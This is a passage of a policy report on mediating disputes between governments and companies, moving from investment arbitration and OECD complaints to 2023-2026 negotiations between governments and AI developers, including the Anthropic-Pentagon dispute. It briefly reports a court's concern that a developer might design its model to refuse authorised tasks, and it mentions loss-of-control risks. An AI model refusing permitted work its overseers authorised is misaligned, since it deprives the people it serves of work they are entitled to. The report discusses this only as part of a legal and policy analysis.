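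Governments and companies do settle, though. ICSID reports that about a third of concluded arbitrations were settled or otherwise discontinued. In roughly a fifth of all concluded arbitrations, both sides asked the tribunal to stop or to record their settlement as an award. Some of these cases may have had an undisclosed mediator. But the figures suggest that many companies and governments reach terms only after the company has filed a claim and a tribunal is about to decide the case.

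### Why officials fear signing a settlement

An agreement that benefits a country can still harm the official who signs it. Chew, Reed and Thomas (2018), in *Survey on Obstacles to Settlement of Investor-State Disputes*, asked 97 experienced practitioners and academics why these disputes do not settle more often, and 47 replied. Of these, 33 thought the state was the more reluctant side, 14 thought both sides were equally reluctant, and none chose the investor.

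The respondents also scored 29 possible obstacles. These were the five with the highest scores, with examples that respondents gave:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| It is easier for the state to let a tribunal decide | A state refused to settle for no damages, because it could blame the previous administration, and then lost more than $50 million |
| Media coverage pushes the state to take a firmer line | A state would not settle "even for US$1" |
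| Officials fear public criticism | Two hostile neighbouring states would not discuss water or borders, partly because the opposition would call it a sell-out |
| A budget for a settlement is harder to get than money for an award | Officials in a Latin American state struggled to get approval for large cash payments, while paying in debt was easier |
| The subject is politically sensitive | Australia could not have settled with Philip Morris over plain packaging for tobacco |

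Corruption ranked seventh, but when respondents explained a party's reluctance in their own words, they mentioned fear of corruption allegations 15 times, more than any other reason except the wish to avoid responsibility. An official who agrees to pay a foreign company may have to justify the decision years later to an auditor or a prosecutor, perhaps under a new government. Obeying a tribunal's order does not carry that risk. A speech published by the Singapore Judiciary, *25th Annual IBA Arbitration Day*, describes the result as "bureaucratic indecision", in which each official is safest deciding nothing.

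Refusing can also be reasonable from the state's point of view. ICSID finds that investors won at least part of their claim in 49 per cent of the cases that tribunals decided, and received no damages in 54 per cent. An official who waits for the tribunal has about an even chance that the state pays nothing, and can blame the tribunal if the state has to pay.

The survey has several weaknesses, which its report acknowledges. The sample was small and included few people who mainly represent states, and the researchers already suspected that the obstacles lay with governments. States are also always defending against claims in this system, which makes them look more stubborn. Disputes that the parties settled before anyone filed a claim may be quite different.

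Even so, the survey answers matter for any proposal to put an intermediary between a government and a company. In bargaining theory, parties miss deals because each hides the worst terms it would accept. Many of these officials apparently pass up deals they know about, because accepting even a good one would leave them exposed. A mediator does not solve that problem by finding a figure both sides could accept. Lack of institutional support for settlement was among the five least relevant obstacles, so another institution may not help much by itself.

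Chew and colleagues raise the possibility that officials would bear less of the responsibility for accepting a settlement if a commission of eminent people recommended it and gave detailed reasons, but they leave this to further research. A group of governments could perhaps provide this cover better than a single mediator, but it would have to work partly in public, since a secret mediator cannot take the blame for an unpopular deal. The parties could keep their talks confidential and publish only the final recommendation. Governments that settled would still face critics who, as one respondent put it, brand them "puppets of foreign interests", and a recommendation from foreign governments might make that charge more convincing.

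### Complaints to National Contact Points

Governments sometimes act as intermediaries between companies and people those companies may have harmed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines on responsible conduct for multinational companies. The guidelines are only recommendations to companies, but governments that adhere to them must set up a National Contact Point, which promotes the guidelines and handles complaints (Global NAPs, *OECD National Contact Points (NCPs)*). The network covers 52 countries, according to the Economic Research Institute's *OECD Annual Report on National Contact Point Activity in 2025* (2026).

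A person or organisation from any country can complain to a national contact point about a company that operates in or from that contact point's country. According to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* (2025), the contact point makes an initial assessment, offers mediation, and issues recommendations and public statements. Diplomats call this kind of help "good offices". The mediation is normally private.

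The company can turn down mediation, but the office may still publish its view of the case. The OECD's *Increasing impact, addressing challenges* reports that 77 per cent of the cases that ended without agreement in 2023 included recommendations. Refusing can therefore hurt a company's reputation, whereas a government can ignore an offer of ICSID mediation without the public ever hearing of it.

The procedure's success rate depends greatly on which cases are counted. For 2023 the OECD reported "73% of agreements in cases with mediation", which presumably means that nearly three-quarters of mediated cases ended in agreement. But many cases never reach mediation. According to *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019), by OECD Watch, a network of civil-society organisations, the contact points concluded 34 cases in 2018, of which 11 reached mediation and 4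 ended in some kind of agreement. That is 36 per cent of the mediated cases but only 12 per cent of all concluded cases. 2018 was a poor year, and the OECD itself noted a substantial decrease from 2017.

Companies that agree to mediate are probably more willing to compromise than those that refuse, which would partly explain the higher rates. An agreement may also fail to provide a remedy. By OECD Watch's count, only two cases brought by NGOs led to a remedy in 2018.

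The procedure is slow and follow-up is uneven. The average case in 2023 took 962 days, more than two and a half years. Among the cases without agreement, 62 per cent included plans for the office to check what the company did next. Twelve per cent of contact points had no procedures for handling cases.

These offices have a conflict of interest because they sit inside governments that may want the company's taxes, jobs and exports. An office can still be fair, but complainants have reason to worry, and an outside government in dispute with a company would have the same worry about an intermediary from the company's home government. Complaining can also be risky. In March 2020 an OECD working party expressed deep concern about alleged pressure intended to silence people who bring cases (OECD 2020). A confidential, voluntary procedure does little for a weaker party if the stronger one can punish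 it for taking part.

### The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights

Oil and mining companies often work in violent places and depend on guards, soldiers or police for protection. In 2000 the British and American governments, companies and NGOs established the Voluntary Principles to guide companies on protecting their operations without abusing people's rights. *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, by the international human rights federation FIDH, traces the principles to abuses by private guards and security services in countries including Colombia, Nigeria, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The founding governments were the home governments of several large companies and did not include those of the countries where the abuses had happened.

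The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Governance Rules* (2021) divide its members into three "pillars": companies, governments and NGOs. The members meet regularly, whether or not there is a dispute, and nobody mediates between them. NGOs have a formal place beside the states, as they did in the Mindanao contact group, but here the companies are members too. Joining is voluntary, and the *Governance Rules* (2024) include a separate admission procedure for each pillar.

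The members disagreed from the start about how much they had promised. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Moving Beyond Voluntarism* recalls that most companies stressed the word "voluntary", while most NGOs wanted measurement and firmer enforcement. The members did not formally adopt criteria for taking part until a 2007 meeting in Washington, according to the Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Participation and Accountability Criteria* (2022). The criteria now include reporting guidelines for all three pillars. Britain, for example, has to produce a full report every three years and an update every year. The UK Government (2022) also values the initiative as an "open and frank forum", but that openness may be harder to maintain if members expect others to publish what they admit.

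A company can come to treat a non-binding promise as mandatory. IHRB reports that at a meeting in Toronto, a company executive asked why people still called the principles "voluntary", since the standards became mandatory for his company once it had joined. None of the other participants disagreed. This suggests that repeated meetings with governments and critics can change what a company considers normal, but the executive's remark is weak evidence of how guards behave at a mine.

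The Voluntary Principles Initiative had 9 governments, 28 companies, 10 NGOs and 6 observers when Britain held the chair in 2014–15, according to the UK Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*. It has since grown to more than 75 members and observers, according to its *Activities Report 2025/26* (2026). As with groups of friends, growth shows that organisations want to join, and a company may do so because it already behaves well or because it wants to appear to. Researchers would need to compare similar sites run by members and non-members to find out whether the principles reduced abuses, and members' own reports are no substitute for that comparison.

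### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 Muslims at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Seventeen governments and eight companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, supported it at the launch, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*.

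The governments negotiated the text directly with the companies, in private. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder Community*, civil-society groups saw the text only once it was final and could not change it. Access Now (2019), a digital rights organisation, complained that New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, met civil society only a day before the release. Keeping the talks small probably made them faster, but it also meant that the people most likely to object to vague wording saw it too late to get it fixed.

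The EFF, an American digital rights group, objected to the wording, criticising the unclear definition of "terrorism" and the goal of "eliminating" content. Platforms that delete violent videos without keeping copies can destroy evidence that human rights defenders need, as had happened with material from Syria and Ukraine.

Some practical results followed. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* page lists three protocols that connect governments and companies during an online crisis, none of which existed at the time of the attack. The ministry also credits the Call with driving reform of the companies' own counter-terrorism forum, which gained independent status and dedicated resources. The ministry helped lead the Call, so its account is likely to be favourable. One of the protocols is also European and another came from the industry, so the Call does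 not deserve all the credit. Still, governments and companies now have a working line of communication that people can check and use, which is more than many declarations achieve.

New Zealand and France tried to remedy the lack of consultation by creating a civil-society advisory network, which grew to more than fifty organisations and individuals. In *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, the network's co-chairs at the time, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, praised the unscripted round table in New York between national leaders, companies and civil society. The network also examined how well a sample of governments and companies had kept their commitments, and published its findings in the *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023).

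That same month the Internet Governance Project, a research group, left the network. It wrote in *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023) that the governments did not really enforce the commitments and that some had no interest in critical advice. It also accused many fellow members of holding back criticism to protect their access to policymakers. *Full of Sound and Fury*, by the Free Speech Union, an advocacy group hostile to the Call, quotes the project's Milton Mueller as saying that evaluators were "indirectly threatened" with the embarrassment their adverse reports would cause. These claims come from one departing member, and the network did publish an evaluation.

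The complaint about access is plausible even without the alleged threat. An organisation that depends on governments for its seat has a reason to be polite to them. The advisers also had no vote on the text and could not insist on meeting on matters of substance at one party's request, a right the Mindanao parties had given their contact group. A civil-society member of any intermediary group may benefit more from the power to publish and the freedom to leave without losing funding than from a seat at the summit.

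AEI's *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call* notes that the Call has since extended its work into research on algorithms and artificial intelligence, and sees its scope creeping towards human rights online more generally. The Call has also acquired a foundation, and Tech Policy Press published an argument that the whole community of governments, companies and civil society should govern it. The disagreement about who gets to decide, which began in the original negotiation, therefore continues.

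### How companies differ from armed groups

A company already has the legal recognition that many armed movements seek. The FMLN and the MILF gained standing when foreign governments dealt with them, which gave intermediaries something to offer. A large company can contact ministers directly, so an intermediary would need to offer it something else, such as a credible account of what the government will accept, or terms that its competitors will also have to meet.

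The MILF's negotiators had to convince a Central Committee and thousands of fighters, whereas a chief executive has to convince a board and, less directly, shareholders who can sell their shares or vote against management. A company therefore needs a business reason to make a concession, such as avoiding a worse law. Companies can often decide faster than governments. Respondents to the survey by Chew and colleagues said states had missed chances to settle because too many officials had to approve the offer.

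Concessions can put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors, a problem with few parallels in peace talks. If one company delays a product and its competitors don't, it may lose customers for good, so it will want to know whether they face the same terms before it accepts any. The Voluntary Principles and the Christchurch Call dealt with this by bringing in many companies at once, which investment mediation normally does not do. But competition law restricts agreements between competitors on when to sell their products, so a government or an intermediary may have to talk to each company separately.

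Confidentiality matters more when a company has trade secrets to protect. A leak of its negotiating limits hurts it in one negotiation, but a competitor can use leaked details of how a product works for years, even if the talks succeed. A company therefore has reason to prefer one mediator to a group of five, or to insist that most of the group never see technical material. ICSID's rules would protect the company's documents only as far as the law allows, and the government it is negotiating with may be able to change that law.

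Some companies can leave a country more easily than others. Investors in the survey seemed willing to settle largely because they wanted to keep their investment, which they often valued more than damages. A mine cannot be moved, and the Salvadoran guerrillas could not take their cause to another country. A company that sells an online service can withdraw it from one market and keep the rest of its business. Its threat to leave is more believable, and it may not be as eager to settle as mining and energy investors are.

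The largest difference is that a company is subject to the law of the state it bargains with, or at least of the states where it does business. This gives governments power over the company during the talks, but it also lets the company appeal to courts and enforce contracts. Non-binding talks can therefore end in a binding agreement, with less need for witnesses or guarantors than in a civil war.

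A company's legal protection depends on where it is from. A foreign investor can often bring a treaty claim before a tribunal outside the country, and the government knows it may lose there. A company in dispute with its home government can use ICSID mediation if the government agrees, but arbitration under the ICSID Convention is for foreign investors. If mediation fails, the company must rely mainly on the domestic courts, which apply laws that the government can ask the legislature to rewrite.

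## How governments and frontier developers have bargained, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have usually negotiated with frontier developers directly and asked them for voluntary promises. The European Union instead had independent experts write a code of practice for developers to sign. The most damaging dispute has been between Anthropic and the US military, who argued for months over contract terms and then went to court.

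### Promises at summits, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. At a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain that November, several developers agreed that governments should help with such tests. Sixteen companies went further in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

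No government could enforce these promises. The governments wanted early access to models but could offer little in return beyond prestige and the hope of lighter regulation. The developers could withhold the models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had still not let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

The Bletchley agreement did not specify which models governments would test, for how long or with what kind of access, so each side could interpret its commitments in its own way. An intermediary could have raised those questions before the announcement, but the hosts presumably wanted an agreement to announce, and vague wording made one easier to reach.

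### The European code: outsiders write the text

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the model helping someone make weapons. The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice. A developer can follow the code to show that it complies, or choose another method and justify it to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

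The Commission wanted a code that was specific enough to be useful and that the large American developers would sign. The developers wanted legal certainty without having to delay launches or disclose trade secrets. They could refuse to sign or keep a model out of Europe, as Meta said in 2024 it would do with one of its models. But the Act let the Commission write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. A developer that let the process fail risked getting rules it had not helped to shape.

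In September 2024 the Commission named thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The participants came from companies, universities, civil-society groups and bodies representing authors and publishers.

| Date | Step |
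|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting with nearly 1,000 participants |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, mostly principles and broad measures |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with more detail |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, shorter and more streamlined |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, about ten weeks after the deadline of 2 May |

Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs decided what to change. As with a mediator's non-paper, no company had to make the first offer on subjects such as outside testing. But the chairs published every draft, so everyone could see which clauses they had weakened.

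The developers also had their own meetings with the chairs. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, complained that developers attended dedicated workshops while other participants could often do little more than submit and vote on questions online. The chairs would have struggled to judge what was practical without asking the people who build the models, but the other participants did not think they had comparable access. When later drafts moved in the developers' direction, critics suspected that the private meetings were the reason.

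One of the sharpest arguments was over fundamental rights. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third required developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. It moved risks to fundamental rights onto a second list that developers could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that this made a legal requirement optional. The final code keeps the four compulsory risks, but tells developers to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

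The copyright chapter satisfied few people. Groups representing authors, publishers and musicians thought it was too weak. Google agreed to sign the code but complained that it might depart from European copyright law and expose trade secrets. The US government had objected to the drafts in April 2025.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

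The chairs had no power over these companies, yet most of the leading American developers accepted their text despite the US government's objections. They did so largely because companies that refuse the code must still obey the AI Act, which gave the Commission the power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Experts drafting a purely voluntary text would have had much less leverage.

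The Commission picked the chairs, organised the process and, together with the member states, judged whether the result was adequate, so the chairs also lacked the neutrality of a jointly chosen mediator. Developers could tolerate this because they had good access to the chairs and could still refuse to sign. The civil-society groups had no comparable leverage, since the code did not need their signatures.

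### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic had worked with the US military before they fell out. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

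Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth did not want any supplier to have a veto over the military. On 9 January 2026 he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have given other suppliers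 a reason to ask for one.

Anthropic could withhold Claude, although it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The Pentagon could withhold the contract and threaten Anthropic's business with other government agencies and thousands of defence contractors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated directly with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanging emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay and gave an interview about the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars", and unnamed people described the talks to reporters. Both negotiators mentioned the "noise" in their emails.

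Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

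Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3.47pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. Hours later OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

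The public deadline made it much harder for either side to give way. After Amodei's statement, accepting the Pentagon's terms would have looked like going against his conscience, and Hegseth would have seemed to let a supplier dictate to him if he extended the deadline. An intermediary might have helped before 24 February by trying out compromise wording with each of them, when neither had publicly committed to a final answer.

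### How close they came to a deal

Negotiations continued after the ban. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." He asked for one more change, replacing "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in a clause about the bulk collection of data. The difference could matter because the first phrase suggests that the Pentagon needs legal permission for what it does, while the second could mean only that it must not break the law.

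The commentator thezvi quotes the email in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* and notes that, 17 minutes after Michael sent it, a memo by Amodei leaked to the technology news site The Information. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation the same day.

It is unclear whether the leak wrecked a nearly finished deal, because the California court dates the formal designation to 3 March, the day before the email. Michael may also have exaggerated how close the two sides were to agreement in order to get a quick answer, since he wrote that he was running out of time. Still, the email is good evidence that the Pentagon's negotiator thought a change of wording could settle the matter.

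The two sides later disagreed about what they had said to each other. Michael claimed publicly that 15 witnesses had heard Amodei say he would consider an exception, and that Heck had attended only 20 minutes of four months of talks. In November he said that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That list is much broader than the two uses in the court's account. Observers trusted by both sides, with an agreed record like the one in Mindanao, could have settled some of these points.

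An observer could not have settled who should decide how the military uses a model it has paid for, because the two sides' positions were harder to compromise on than a number of weeks. Thayer (2026), defending the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic said that giving up its limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it.

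Parties that disagree on a principle can sometimes agree on a clause, and by March the Pentagon and Anthropic seem to have been trying to do so. The greater obstacle to mediation was probably that the Pentagon had little need of it. It had OpenAI as a supplier, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. A quiet compromise would have done little to show other companies what happens when they refuse.

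### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how they differ, and this has allowed the courts to reach opposite results without directly contradicting each other:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
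|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Practical effect | A permanent injunction blocks this designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon may remove Claude and keep it out of its contracts |

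Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it notice and a hearing, and gone beyond what the law allows. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models after delivery, which the government later dropped. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) notes that Lin also refused to delay her order even briefly.

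The appeals court in Washington thought that Anthropic's motives did not matter. Its majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Anthropic says it trains Claude not to do certain things, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary. The majority also concluded that the order responded to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public advocacy, whereas Lin had found retaliation.

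Courts gave Anthropic more protection than any non-binding group could, though not everything it wanted. The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's order. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon kept removing Claude from its systems, and FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says* reports that a government lawyer told Lin in July that it would finish by 30 September. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's contract.

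Many outsiders joined the dispute as supporters of one side. The Washington court's records list briefs for Anthropic from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). Some of these supporters have the standing in Washington that an intermediary would need, but the Pentagon would have little reason to confide in someone who had just signed a brief against it.

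On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

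The morning after Anthropic's first day of trading on the stock market, with its shares already falling, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The dispute began over two contract clauses but now affects Anthropic's investors too, and both sides have more reason to avoid appearing to back down.

### Agreements reached in the same months

The Trump administration also made agreements with AI developers in 2026, including one with Anthropic while the two were fighting in court.

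In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models. According to Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, the companies were to supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that CAISI could find out what the models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic had made testing agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

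Only the developers could give the government this access, but they had a reason to cooperate. A day earlier, the New York Times had reported that the White House was considering tighter oversight, possibly including a group with the power to review models before release. Engadget's writer thinks the treatment of Anthropic also encouraged companies to sign. That is plausible, but one can't tell from the timing alone which reason mattered more.

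CAISI is part of the US government, so it is not an intermediary. But its job is to measure what models can do, and its staff can discuss a test result with a developer without also having to negotiate a military contract.

In June Trump signed an executive order that asked, but did not require, developers to give the government access to frontier models before a wider release. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, writes that an earlier draft had a much longer review period, and that the administration agreed on the order after months of infighting. By early July, officials were negotiating with companies over voluntary release standards, which would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad.

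The infighting suggests that mediation would be difficult, because the government's position depended on which of its officials prevailed. A developer that reached an understanding with one office could not be sure that the others would respect it. ICSID's rules would have each party name someone with authority to settle, but identifying that person in a negotiation over AI policy may take months.

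The administration also used compulsory powers in June, when it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It argued that the models' security restrictions might fail, endangering national security. A few weeks later, the government agreed on new guardrails with Anthropic and lifted the controls, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*.

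Anthropic and the government could make a deal even while they were suing and denouncing each other. Their disagreement over exports concerned a fault that engineers could look for and try to fix. Anthropic could improve its guardrails without giving up any of its principles, and the government could lift the controls without admitting that it had been wrong to impose them. The dispute over the military contract could not be settled this way, because the Pentagon objected to the company having any say at all.

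Lin later treated the government's interest in Mythos as evidence against the government, finding that plans to work with Anthropic in sensitive areas did not fit with a genuine fear of sabotage. Her reasoning implies that a government that cooperates with a company on one matter may weaken its legal case on another. An intermediary would have to consider how a court might later interpret the talks, and agree with the parties at the outset on what they could use as evidence.

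### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The appeals court had ruled against Anthropic four days earlier. The Pentagon was due to finish removing Claude the day after the signing.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the main terms. Each company promises to do four things:

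- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to see that problems are fixed
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company deals with what they find

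The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. The accord adds that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Until then, the accord creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Each company can therefore presumably choose its own auditor, and its own directors will decide what to do about a bad report.

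The government got a public commitment without passing a law, and the companies got rules loose enough for all of them to accept. Because the companies signed together, none had to promise outside audits while its main American rivals promised nothing. The European code had offered a similar reassurance, but Meta stayed out of it. Meta may have signed the American accord because it requires much less than the European code, or because the company wanted to stay on good terms with its home government.

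The accord brings in outsiders as auditors, who examine whether a company's controls work and report to its board. Their job does not include finding out what the government would accept or proposing terms to both sides. If they took on that work too, companies might be less willing to open their systems, for fear that the auditors' findings would reach the government.

The signatories also left some basic terms to be defined later. In an executive order the same day, Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave the government 60 days to propose a definition of the new term.

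## Who could stand between a government and a developer

A mediator in a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon would have to meet five requirements. Both parties would have to accept it, and neither could be paying it or have other leverage over it. It would need enough technical knowledge to tell a real engineering limit from a bargaining position. It would also have to keep secrets and be able to reach the people who can agree to terms. By the end of 2026, several governments and organisations were active enough in AI to be worth considering. Each fails at least one requirement, but they don't all fail the same ones, which is an argument for using a group instead of a single mediator.

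### Norway, Finland and the call for control

Norway is an obvious candidate because of its work in Colombia, Sri Lanka and Venezuela, but it now has a public position on AI. On 21 September 2026, its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement during the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and lists 22 signatories, who are leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

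The signatories want mandatory testing of models before release, and they want companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

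The statement is non-binding and, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out, does not openly ask for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list. Switzerland is also absent.

Whether signing disqualifies a state depends on the dispute. If a government wants a developer to delay a release for testing, the developer will see the signatories as on the government's side, because they have already said that such testing should be mandatory. In the Pentagon dispute, the Pentagon would see them as on Anthropic's side, because the leaders wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, which is closer to Anthropic's position on lethal autonomous warfare than to "all lawful uses".

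A group that holds an opinion can still mediate. The leading American developers accepted outside evaluators in the White House accord eight days later, so the demand is hardly hostile to them. A mediator who leans towards one side can also be the most credible person to give that side bad news.

But Norway and Finland have done more than sign. Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the issue, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports. A state that is gathering support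 for an international inspectorate will have trouble persuading a company to say privately how much inspection it would accept.

The American government would be even harder to persuade. The day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that international supervision of AI was a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to Anews' *British premier calls for single set of global AI standards* (2026). Washington may not care that mediation differs from supervision if the mediator has just signed a call for supervision.

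### Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and France

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued in October at Chatham House, a London policy institute, that like-minded countries should form coalitions to build and govern AI. The institute's comment *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes all the signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish statement as arguably "middle powers". Solomon has also been discussing an international technology stability board, according to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a Russian news report. These plans could make Canada a customer of the developers, a competitor and a rule-maker all at once, which would make it harder for Canada to present itself as a neutral mediator.

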